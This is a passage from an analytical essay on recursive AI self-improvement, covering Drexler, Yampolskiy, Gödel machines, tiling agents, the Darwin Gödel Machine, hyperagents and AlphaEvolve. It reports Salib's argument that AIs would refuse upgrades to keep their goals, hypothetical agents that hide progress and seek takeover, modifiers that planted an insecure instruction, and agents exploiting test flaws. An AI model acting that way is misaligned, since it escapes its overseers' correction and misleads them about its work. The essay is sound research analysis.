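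Drexler concludes that his model contains "no locus of activity" that corresponds to recursive self-improvement. He cites the AI research community as proof that loosely connected work is enough to advance every part of the technology. The community's success does prove this, but it doesn't show whether such work is the fastest arrangement. So it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument for a single agent, which rested partly on how badly separate minds combine their ideas.

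Drexler argues that improving AI is no easier for one self-improving machine than for a large network of tasks, even if the single machine can seem simpler to imagine. Drawing a boundary round a system, he writes, "does not simplify its contents". Whatever is inside the boundary must still find new algorithms, choose experiments, prepare data, run tests and work out why a training run failed. Saying that "the agent improves itself" names this research and development without explaining how it gets done. In Drexler's view, the usual account fills that gap by assuming an unexplained breakthrough in machine learning. The same assumption would support the case for AI services at least as well.

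Drexler also argues that self-transforming agents would be "strictly more difficult to implement" than an improving development process. Such an agent would need all the abilities that the process needs, and those abilities would also have to be tightly integrated, work without outside help and direct the agent's own actions in the world.

The first half of this argument is hard to fault, because moving work into a single agent doesn't reduce the work. "Strictly" is a stronger claim, and it holds only if the agent must do everything the collection of services does and more. A collection has its own difficulties, because its parts have to exchange results in forms the others can use, and something has to detect when two of them are working against each other. If integration turned out to be easy, a single system might be easier to build.

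Drexler has a further argument, which concerns the order of events:

1. A self-improving agent would need to be good at developing AI before it became good enough at everything else to be a danger to the world.
2. Weaker systems with some of the same skill would come before it, and developers would know how to train and use them.
3. Those developers would put the skill to work on their ordinary research as soon as they had it.

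By the time anyone could build a complete AI researcher into an autonomous agent, the same ability would already be speeding up the wider development process. That process could then produce such agents, but Drexler concludes that they would add little practical value to what it already offered. He assumes that capable systems follow less capable ones at intervals long enough for people to learn from them. If a system went from useful research assistant to superhuman strategist in an afternoon, as in the fastest of Yudkowsky's scenarios, developers would hardly have time to use it as an assistant.

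### What language models changed

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with sensing, well before ChatGPT, that people would first meet truly powerful AI as a collection of services rather than as one inscrutable, independent agent.

Drexler was less satisfied when he reviewed the report section by section in 2023. He thought its abstract model still fitted AI development quite well, but the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, hold a conversation, answer medical questions and write code.

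If ordinary training on large amounts of text puts broad abilities into one system, nobody has to integrate them by hand, which removes much of the extra difficulty that Drexler had assigned to building a single agent. He conceded that language models weakened his argument about difficulty significantly, though he did not consider this decisive. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them even though the growth of AI services had made them less valuable.

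Other parts of Drexler's model proved more accurate. He noted that the most striking uses of AI in AI development were language models helping to train language models. One model can write training examples for another, or grade its answers during reinforcement learning, and neither job requires a model to change itself. He also thought learning looked more sharply separated from performance than before, since a language model learns an enormous amount from text without acting in the world. He added that fast, fully recursive basic research had not yet happened.

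Drexler had two reasons for thinking the damage to the argument was limited. First, developers adapt a general model to particular jobs, with further training or with instructions, because an adapted model is cheaper and more reliable. Broad training also makes a model easier to specialise. Second, his open agency model organises powerful AI as a set of distinct roles, such as planning, doing the work and auditing it. He stressed that the scheme describes roles and not the systems that fill them, so that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Copies of one broadly capable model could fill every role, just as doctors with the same training can work in different departments.

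This answer preserves the model, but the division between developer and product now depends on how people organise the systems rather than on what the systems can do. The 2019 translator could not do AI research because it had never acquired the ability. A general model working as a translator may well be able to do AI research, and it translates because somebody has given it that job.

Broad models also let one improvement help more of the development process. If copies of one model write code, run tests and read research papers, a better model improves all three at once, whereas a better specialised program for designing chips does not improve the one that writes benchmarks. With broad models, Drexler's many services start to look like Good's single ultraintelligent machine, although each new version is still a separate system that somebody has trained, tested and put in place of the old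 one.

### Removing friction from research

Drexler earlier wrote about the loop mainly as a prospect, but in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, which appeared after June 2025, he says that "systemic recursive improvement" has begun. He describes it as many tools gradually removing friction from AI research.

Drexler's first example is the automatic calculation of gradients. Training a neural network requires gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Researchers used to work out the formulas by hand for each new family of models, which was slow and easy to get wrong. The software library Theano and later libraries automated this work. Drexler credits them with opening neural networks, once a specialist craft, to many more people, and with helping to set off the deep learning boom once large datasets and fast graphics chips were available.

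Choosing hyperparameters is another case. Trying every combination of four values for each of five settings takes 1,024 training runs. Newer methods use the results so far to decide which combination to try next, or give many combinations a short trial and drop the weak ones early. According to the essay, these methods often reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten or so, which here would leave the equivalent of about a hundred runs. Other tools search for network designs or write the low-level programs that make graphics chips run efficiently.

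No tool of this kind transforms the field alone. A project might need 30 days each for preparing data, writing code and running experiments, and 10 days for analysing the results. A tool that makes coding ten times as fast would shorten the project from 100 days to 73, and even instant coding would leave 70. If every stage became ten times as fast, the project would take 10 days. Drexler likewise argues that relaxing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while breaking all of them "would mean a revolution". A field could therefore accumulate impressive tools for years with modest effect, then speed up sharply as the last slow stages became faster.

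The essay is more persuasive about reducing friction in AI research than about recursion. Theano was an ordinary program, not an AI system, so its success shows that better tools speed up AI research, which nobody doubted. The loop depends on Drexler's claim that the tools are "often" AI systems which the same research goes on to improve, but he doesn't measure how much one round of better tools speeds up the next. Yudkowsky's test is to imagine that researchers unexpectedly received the tools of five years from now. The loop is already strong if they would then make the following five years' progress in two, and still weak if they would only finish this year's projects early. The savings Drexler describes are consistent with either result.

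Drexler calls the feedback in this loop "human-mediated" because researchers choose the tools, connect them and decide what to do with the results. In the 2019 model, people could stay in any role, though he expected them to move gradually from technical work to describing tasks and judging the results. By the time of the essay, he no longer questioned whether research tasks would be completely automated, only when.

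### Description, prediction and recommendation

Critics and admirers of Drexler often disagree because they think he is making different kinds of claim. He says his model both describes AI development and prescribes a way of doing it, and he considers it fortunate that the two coincide. He also makes predictions, and evidence bears differently on descriptions, prescriptions and predictions.

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
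|---|---|---|
| AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, and finished systems are separate from the process that makes them | Description | Laboratories that work in some other way |
| Machines will take over these tasks step by step, and the work will keep its present structure | Prediction | A system that does the whole job in a way nobody can divide into stages |
| Broad and powerful AI services will exist before powerful self-modifying agents do | Prediction | Somebody building such an agent first |
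| Developers should keep to this arrangement on purpose | Recommendation | Evidence that it is much slower, or no safer |

The argument is weakest in moving from the first row to the second. Drexler thinks that automation is unlikely to "obliterate" the structure of research and development, because that structure is deep and universal. Some of it surely is, since no one can test a system before it exists and a training run needs a design. But research is also divided into specialties because one person can learn only so much in a lifetime, and a language model trained on most of the literature doesn't have that limit. The sequence of stages seems likely to last, but the division into specialists has already weakened in the way Drexler acknowledged in 2023.

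Drexler's readers differ over how much forecasting he does. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* says that his more recent writing aims to show which kinds of system people could build, so that they can choose better among them. It describes this writing as neither a straight prediction of how people will build AI nor quite a prescription for how they should. But the same essay lists the improvement of AI as a whole among his insights into where the technology is going, and calls it "much more inevitable" than recursive self-improvement, which is a fairly bold prediction.

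In 2019, besides recommending the services model, Drexler suggested treating the automation of AI research as an early sign that the technology was about to accelerate, and shifting research effort towards that automation. Somebody who feared a fast loop might well have advised shifting effort away from it. Drexler thought the automation was coming anyway, and that an open development process would make it easier to guide.

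Drexler develops the advice in a follow-up essay, *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*. Research groups now choose projects largely by how hard they are, because skilled people are scarce, development takes months and many attempts fail. As automation cuts months of work to days, groups will choose less by difficulty and more by the value of the result. Drexler therefore wants them to start on important projects while they are still hard, partly because those already working on a problem will be the first to notice when it becomes easy. He would develop scientific tools and medical advances early and hold back systems that weaken biosecurity or strategic stability. He also cares about the order of advances, such as whether methods for understanding AI systems arrive before more capable systems do.

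An agent with a single plan could adopt such a sequence, but nobody can adopt it for a development process with no central control. The order of discoveries will depend on what thousands of laboratories, funders and researchers each decide to pursue. Drexler recognises this difficulty. He writes that most groups expect the acceleration, but researchers advance their careers through visible progress on established measures, and organisations resist changing direction in response to a trend that isn't yet obvious to everyone.

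## Whether an agent that rewrites itself remains the same system

An agent can carry one plan through many upgrades only if something about it lasts from each version to the next. The surgeon has one body and wakes up in it after every operation, so it is clear what lasts in her case. A program has no such body, and its parts can change independently.

### What can survive an upgrade

A hypothetical coding agent called Otter trains a larger model from scratch, and the company that runs Otter installs it in place of the old one. The scaffold stays the same, including Otter's saved notes. The agent still runs on the same computers, has the same name and fixes the same kinds of bug. But none of its weights come from the old model, and nobody can read the new weights well enough to check whether its goals are the same. The staff who send it bug reports would call it the same agent, while an engineer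 who compared the two models would call it a new agent with the old scaffold.

Other changes to Otter keep and lose different things:

| Change | Scaffold | Weights | Hardware | Role | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter rewrites its own tools | new | same | same | same | probably the same |
| Otter trains its model further | same | altered | same | same | may drift |
| The company moves Otter to faster chips | same | same | new | same | probably the same |
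| The company installs a new model | same | new | same | same | unknown |
| A bank buys a copy to answer complaints | same | same | new | new | depends on how far its instructions set them |

Most of these candidates give odd results when used alone. Identical weights can run on thousands of computers at once, some for competing customers, so having the same weights doesn't pick out a single agent. Hardware does pick out a single agent, but that agent would cease to exist whenever a data centre replaced its chips. If the agent is whatever fills a role, a person who took over the job would count as the same agent. If the code has to match exactly, correcting one typing error produces a new agent.

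The agent account depends on goals persisting, because Omohundro's agent may change everything about itself except its goal. Many of those other changes could still matter to its makers. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides a self-modifying agent into five parts: the range of things it can represent, its method of learning, its rule for accepting edits, its memory, and the interface through which it receives reward. An edit that improves performance now can damage the agent's ability to learn from later correction without changing the reward.

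### A compiler that runs on itself

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorts programs that change themselves into three levels:

- **Self-modification** changes the code without making it better. Some computer viruses rewrite their own text to escape detection and go on doing exactly what they did before.
- **Self-improvement** makes the program perform better, usually by tuning it, but leaves its basic method alone. The easy gains come first and later ones get rarer and smaller.
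- **Recursive self-improvement** makes the program better at getting better. It can replace the original method with a completely different one, and do so several times.

Inventing a faster kind of memory would reach the third level, but buying more memory doesn't, because the system is no better at improving itself afterwards.

Like Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy uses the example of an optimising compiler run on its own code. In his version, the gains shrink from 20 per cent to 3 per cent and soon to nothing. A correct compiler makes a program faster without changing what the program computes. Running it on itself therefore produces a faster compiler that applies the same optimisations as the old one, and soon there is nothing left for them to improve. It remains the same compiler in the sense that matters to its users, and this is much of the reason it stops improving.

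Recursive self-improvement has to produce a system that works differently from its predecessor. Yampolskiy accepts that most of the source code may then disappear from one generation to the next, and asks what "self" could refer to. To avoid this philosophical problem, he suggests reading "recursive self" in the phrase as "recursive source-code". Such a system, he writes, is "trying to create a different system which is better at achieving same goals". On this reading, the goals persist but the improved program is a separate system, which is close to Drexler's view.

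Yampolskiy also distinguishes direct recursive self-improvement, in which the system makes all the changes, from indirect forms, such as a team of people and programs that improve AI together. He excludes today's AI research from self-improvement because the researchers "remain unenhanced", even though their tools keep getting better. By that reasoning, a laboratory would qualify if its scientists were also getting smarter, so a "self" could be an entire team.

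### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Most of this vagueness disappears in a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes an agent that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite pays. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself. It works as follows:

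1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher, a second program that looks for proofs.
2. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial software, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function.
3. It generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof that making this rewrite now would bring more utility than leaving the software alone.
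4. When it finds a valid proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in step 3 takes into account rewrites the machine could find later. Suppose the machine expects to earn 100 units of reward with its present software. Rewrite A would raise this to 105 but delete the proof searcher. If the machine keeps searching, it will soon find rewrite B, which would raise the reward to 118. Keeping the present software for now is therefore worth 118, so the machine cannot prove that A is better. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and resources. In a later overview, *2006* (2007), he says that this holds even for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher.

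No line of the original program has to survive. The versions count as the same system because they run one after another on the same hardware, and because each had to be proved better by its predecessor's utility function before it could take over. This criterion of identity is clear, but it excludes some useful changes. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore improvements that would help if it cannot prove that they would. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs take too long to find.

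### Trusting a successor with the same goal

Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff drop the requirement that the hardware stay the same. Their 2013 paper on "tiling agents" considers an agent that could pursue its goal by building another agent with the same goal. Self-modification is then a special case in which the new agent shares most of its builder's code, runs on the same machine and replaces the builder. On this view, an agent's "self" includes any successor that shares its goals. The term "tiling" refers to floor tiles, because each agent approves a similar agent, which approves another, in a repeating pattern.

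In the research proposal *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski observes that people usually imagine the predecessor and successor as one agent at different times. But he also gives a broader version of the question, "when can one intelligence trust another?", in which the two need not be the same agent.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that, in a purely logical setting, this trust means being able to prove that whatever the later agents conclude will be true. This is surprisingly hard. For example, an agent might act only when its axioms and rules of proof, T, prove that the action serves its goal. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule.

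1. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, since it wants a successor that can find actions it would not have found. It therefore has to approve the successor's decisions in general.
2. From the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will act only when T proves that the action serves the goal.
3. To conclude that the action really will serve the goal, it must also accept that whatever T proves is true.
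4. T cannot supply that assurance. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T already proves X.
5. Let X be "2 + 2 = 5". If T vouched for all its own proofs, it would vouch for any proof of this too. By Löb's theorem it would then prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and T would be worthless.

This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent can't approve even an exact copy of itself as its successor. It can approve a successor that relies on a weaker set of axioms, because T may be strong enough to prove that weaker set reliable. But the successor is in the same position when it builds its own successor, so the axioms get weaker with every generation, and the agent loses some of its power to reason each time.

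Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself. It offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

Agents that accept good evidence instead of proof don't face the obstacle in this form. People trust their colleagues without proving theorems about them, and an AI could do the same with a successor that it had tested thoroughly. It would lose the guarantee that a proof provides, which matters more the more upgrades it plans. If each upgrade has a 1 per cent chance of losing the goal, the goal has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred upgrades.

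### Reasons to refuse an upgrade

In his full paper of May 2024, Salib argues that a sensible agent would often find such risks too high. He imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paper clips. It made them by bending metal and came to value the bending itself. It then uses the same reward to train a more capable successor, which discovers that casting clips is quicker and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, so it is an improvement by the standard of the original reward, but the first AI would see it as a rival that will use up the metal on casting instead of bending.

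Salib takes the mechanism from experiments with real systems. In one, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. An AI can copy its reward formula, but not the goals it actually learned, which are spread across its unreadable weights.

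Readers of a shorter version of the paper objected that the AI could avoid the danger by changing itself instead of building a separate system. Salib replied that in either case the result may not share the original's goals, and that it would then not want to change back. In a footnote to the full paper, he sets aside the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after every plank has been replaced, because his agent cares only about whether the content of its goals survives.

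Even an exact copy of an AI can have a goal that conflicts with the original's. If an AI's goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, the copy's goal has the same wording, but "it" now refers to the copy, so the two will compete for metal. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what that system does. "Same goal" can therefore mean the same text or the same desired outcome, and only agents with the same desired outcome have reason to cooperate.

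Salib's argument applies less strongly to changes that leave the trained weights alone. Running an AI faster, or on more processors, would not obviously change its goals. Salib grants that improving hardware is fairly low-risk, but says that it may require building a chip factory, which people would notice, and that an AI running at enormous speed might develop new priorities. A simple goal might also be easier to pass on intact than a complicated one.

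Selection may matter more than any of these arguments. If ninety-nine out of a hundred AIs declined to improve themselves, the remaining one could still start the process, and it might be the one that cared least about keeping its goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect self-improvement for much the same reason as Omohundro. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an article on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that an AI might design a more comprehensible kind of AI that could understand itself, which would remove much of Salib's difficulty.

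Salib thinks AIs will recognise the danger of a misaligned successor before they can build one, and will be able to build one before they can align it. If abilities appear in that order, he expects progress to level off at around human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

A cautious AI would need to check each proposed upgrade. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic check can be right about every possible program. Suppose a check always finishes and either accepts or rejects a new version. Someone can then write a new version that runs a copy of the check on its own code, then performs badly if the copy accepts it and well if the copy rejects it. The check is wrong either way, and letting it make random choices doesn't help. The proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, and Rice's theorem, a classical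 result in computer science, extends the limit to other behavioural properties. If having a goal depends only on how a program behaves, no check can always tell whether a successor has kept its predecessor's goal.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and an AI choosing among ordinary upgrades won't necessarily face a program designed to trick it. It can also reject everything it can't verify, though it will then miss some real improvements. The paper's more practical result is about limited tests. If the gate runs each of a finite number of candidates for a fixed time, it can reliably find one that scores higher on the test. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of upgrades in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score.

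### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers who have built self-rewriting agents have given up proof and rely on tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that nobody can prove in practice whether most changes to an AI system will help. A new testing tool, for instance, may help a coding agent that runs on one model and confuse another. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Then it repeats this cycle:

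1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A fixed procedure examines the parent's past failures and suggests a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive, provided that it runs and can still edit code.

After eighty rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The successful changes included viewing files a few lines at a time, and making several attempts at a problem and asking a model to pick the best. In a control run, the original agent did all the rewriting, and progress soon tapered off. This supports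 the claim that agents that solved more tasks were also better at rewriting agents.

Only the scaffold changed, while the weights, the test, the rules of the archive and the procedure that suggested features stayed fixed. When the researchers put a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both scaffolds, the original scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. The improvement was therefore in the scaffold and could transfer to a different model. In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the code and OpenAI's o3-mini was the model tested. If the agent includes its model, one agent rewrote the code and a different agent's score rose.

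The new version also does not replace the old one. A parent stays in the archive and may have several children, each with an equal claim to be its continuation. Branching helps because the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that did worse than their parents, and a system that kept only its latest version would have had to build on those weaker agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several later systems described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), goes further and evaluates an agent by a measure taken over its whole branch of descendants. Live-SWE-agent is closer to a single system that modifies itself, since it rewrites its own tools in the middle of a job.

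### Research agents in 2026

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made more of the system editable. A hyperagent is one program containing a worker, which does the task, and a modifier, which rewrites the whole program, including the modifier. When the task was to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper, the median score on unseen papers rose from 0 to 0.71. This overstates the improvement, because the first version scored 0 by giving its answers in the wrong format. When the researchers stopped the modifier from changing, the median stayed at 0.

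Zhang and colleagues then took modifiers that had evolved on reviewing papers and training robots, and used them to improve a program that grades mathematics. The original modifier had made almost no progress in fifty rounds, whereas the evolved ones made large gains. Nearly all the benefit came from the modifier rather than from the worker that came with it. An identifiable part of the system had therefore become better at making improvements, as it must for the process to count as recursive. They don't claim that the process speeds itself up. The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the selection of parents all lay outside the editable program, and they add that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary".

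Descendants can also inherit unwanted behavior. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave hyperagents some contaminated coding tasks. In response, the modifier added a standing instruction to skip checking whether a website is genuine. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks.

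*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the revision of an agent that does AI research. Over eight days, the system, AIDE², tried 99 rewrites of its scaffold and accepted seven. Its average grade on hidden test data rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that people had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks.

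The human-built agent did all the rewriting. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and didn't change during the run, while the agents it revised ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Pu and colleagues reserve "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also revise and reuse the mechanism behind later updates. By that standard, the eight-day run doesn't qualify, despite its title.

In what they call an ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues had one of the evolved agents do the rewriting and compared it with the human-built one, giving each three runs of fifty steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved agent had improved at research, but the runs varied too much to show which of the two was better at improving research agents.

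The weights can change instead. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrain a model for safety in successive rounds while keeping the search procedure and the tests fixed.

### How far the account has a definite subject

In each of these experiments we can say exactly what improved. In the Darwin Gödel Machine it was a family of scaffolds, and in *Hyperagents* the family included the procedure for revising them. This is less than "an AI that improves itself" suggests, because the underlying model stayed frozen. The boundary between an agent and the system that grades it can also blur. The final AIDE² agent, for example, contains a patch for a scoring script that used to crash whenever a single test case failed.

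The arguments about an agent that follows one long-term plan, hides its progress and guards its purpose assume that its goals make it the same agent through every rewrite. The experiments measured performance, not whether goals persisted. The researchers' programs also dictated when rewrites happened, so the experiments didn't test whether an agent with a choice would refuse. Srikanth and colleagues did measure one trait besides performance, the rate at which an agent exploits flaws in a test instead of doing the job well. It fell from 55 to 32 per cent, although nobody had selected for a lower rate. The change was welcome, but it shows that an agent's conduct can shift considerably when selection is based only on scores.

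If an agent's identity depends on its goals, a successor with new weights on another company's computers can be the same agent, while two identical programs are different agents if each aims to get the metal for itself. An outside observer would see one system building another, as in Drexler's account. To tell whether a single agent was pursuing a single plan, the observer would have to know each version's goals, which neither the developers nor the agent can currently determine by reading the weights.

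## Whether an improving technology has a definite boundary

An agent that rewrites itself has weights, hardware and goals, so we can ask which of them last through an upgrade. A toolmaking trade has no comparable set of parts. If we define the system as the lathes, nothing in it changes. If we define it as the workshops, it improves, but only with steel bought from outside. If we also include the steelworks, it is hard to justify leaving out the railway that delivers the steel. Drexler found no single place in AI development where self-improvement happens, but he still described a process that improves. We can't tell whether that process improves itself or depends on outside help until someone specifies what belongs to it.

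### A search that sped up its own models' training

Google DeepMind, in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), announced a program that had made Google's Gemini language models quicker to train. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models. It searches for better algorithms as follows:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test that can score any changed version of it.
2. AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs into a prompt and asks two language models for changes. Gemini Flash, the faster one, supplies a wide range of ideas, and the more powerful Gemini Pro supplies deeper ones.
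3. The automatic test runs and scores each new program.
4. A database stores the programs, and an evolutionary rule picks the ones that will go into later prompts.

Training a language model largely means multiplying big grids of numbers. A low-level program called a kernel splits each multiplication into blocks that suit the chip, and the best split depends on the shape of the grids and the hardware. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the blocks, which made one important kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Tuning a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide.

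Making the kernel 23 per cent faster shortened the training run by only 1 per cent. A 23 per cent speedup saves about 19 per cent of a job's time, so this kernel must have taken up roughly a twentieth of the run. The size of the improvement therefore depends on whether it is measured for the kernel or for the whole training run.

### Five ways to draw the line

Suppose first that the system is just the Gemini models that proposed the changes. Then the system did not improve, because the search did not change their weights. The new kernel does the same multiplications in less time, so training a later Gemini model with it would make that model more capable only if Google used the saved time for extra training.

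If the system is AlphaEvolve as a whole, including its database and tests, then part of it did improve, because the database filled up with better programs, which led to better suggestions. But this made AlphaEvolve better at only one job, and the resulting faster kernel was used in a training run outside the system. AlphaEvolve could benefit from the kernel only when somebody gave it a newer Gemini model that the kernel had helped to train.

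Google as a whole contains the complete loop. Gemini models propose a rule, engineers install it, training takes less computation, and a newer Gemini model goes into AlphaEvolve. If training also got its proportional share of the recovered computing resources, the same machines could do about 1.7 per cent more training than before. For the loop gain to reach 1, that extra training would have to enable the next AlphaEvolve to find a further 1.7 per cent that the old one would have missed. Google DeepMind has not published a comparison of what the old and new versions find. In 2025 the developers called the gains moderate and said that a round of feedback took months.

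A wider boundary could include both the AI industry and its chip suppliers. It would take in more of the feedback, but that feedback is slower because a new chip can take years to design. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's own AI chip, and Google adopted the change, although ordinary chip-design software found the same saving independently. A year later, Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that it regularly used AlphaEvolve to design TPUs, and that one of the circuits it proposed had gone into the next generation. The chipmaking company Substrate also used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations several times faster, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Even the line between laboratory and supplier is blurred, since Google is both.

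AlphaEvolve also affects the wider economy. It helped a neural network find workable solutions to a power-grid problem in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent, and it improved a logistics company's delivery routes by 10.4 per cent. Data centres run on electricity and are partly funded by profits, so some of these gains presumably contribute to AI development, but that contribution would be very hard to trace.

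| Boundary | What AlphaEvolve improved inside it | What counts as outside help |
|---|---|---|
| The Gemini models in the search | Nothing | The search program, the tests, the engineers |
| AlphaEvolve as a whole | Its stock of programs for the current job | The choice of job, the training of new models |
| Google | Training time, use of data centres, chip design | Chip factories, other firms' research |
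| The AI industry and its chip suppliers | All of that, plus chip simulations and other firms' training | Electricity, investment, customers |
| The whole economy | All of that, plus power grids and deliveries | Almost nothing |

The top row of the table is the one to use for checking whether a model has changed since its last safety test, while forecasting how fast AI will progress requires one of the lower rows. It is true that the economy, in the bottom row, "improves itself", but this tells us little because it was doing so long before there were computers.

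### Hanson's economy and Yudkowsky's project

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was largely about which of these boundaries contains a loop that can take off. Hanson started from tools, and said that one kind of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. These relations can form cycles, and when a cycle is short and the help is strong, a set of tools may improve together very quickly. Such bursts usually run out, and Hanson counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

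Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools especially good at improving one another. UberTool keeps the improvements to itself and uses them only to make its own tool developers more productive, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could provide a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart then led a team that used its own tools to build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. As far as Hanson could tell, its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving them. He thought that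 seeing a demonstration of modern software would hardly have helped the team, because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. The small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Whether the improvement loop that Engelbart's team started has ended depends on where one draws the boundary. The loop died out inside the team, but other people improved the mouse and hypertext and used the results to build more software, so the same inventions became part of a loop in the computer industry that is still running.

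Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed where UberTool would fail. Yudkowsky pointed to a property he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its own further work. He thought human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't because of recursivity and the way early wins make later ones easier. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and he didn't see why an AI's wins should build on one another more than those of people with tools.

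Hanson and Yudkowsky did agree on conditions that affect how far one competitor can get ahead. Hanson listed them, and Yudkowsky accepted the whole list after Hanson reworded one sentence. Leaked information, shared standards and dependence on other firms' products all keep competitors close together. Yudkowsky added that many people can use the same good design at once, whereas an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can keep other AIs off them. In effect, both men were saying that for recursive improvement to happen within a single project, the project would have to depend little on outsiders and let few of its advances spread to them.

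Hanson put his side more fully in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson compares the idea of one small team's AI suddenly outdoing the rest of the world to the plot of a comic book, and gives fifteen reasons against it. He argues that in sixty years of AI research, a system's overall design had made only a modest difference to how well it worked. He also thinks that brains resemble cities and economies, where design matters less than having many useful details, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites don't support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

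*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year. It attributes this mostly to many small changes that add up, and much less to breakthroughs. That fits Hanson's view of how technology improves, but it doesn't show that the small changes have to come from a large community outside the project. A future laboratory that runs thousands of AI researchers might produce thousands of small insights without outside help. It may then have a way to bring its community inside the boundary, which Engelbart did not.

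Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, treats the disagreement as a choice the AI makes between working on its own software and earning money to buy hardware. The AI's intelligence depends on the product *S*^α × *H*^β, where *S* is software quality, *H* is the amount of hardware, and the exponents measure how much each one matters. Hoffman calculates that the AI gets smarter fastest if it spends α/(α + β) of its effort on its software and the rest on earning money. If software and hardware matter equally, it splits its effort evenly between the two activities, whatever hardware costs and even if the price is steadily falling.

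So half of this AI's growth depends on people who will hire it and sell it chips, even though it is trying to improve itself as fast as it can. The other half comes from better algorithms, and whether the AI pulls ahead of its rivals depends on how freely these spread. A single winner is unlikely if projects sell or share their algorithms, because anyone can then assemble an up-to-date AI, but the leader may get a long way ahead if projects keep them secret. Hoffman's formula assumes that the AI can't buy better algorithms or make its own chips, and changing either assumption would move the boundary.

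### The loop as the "self"

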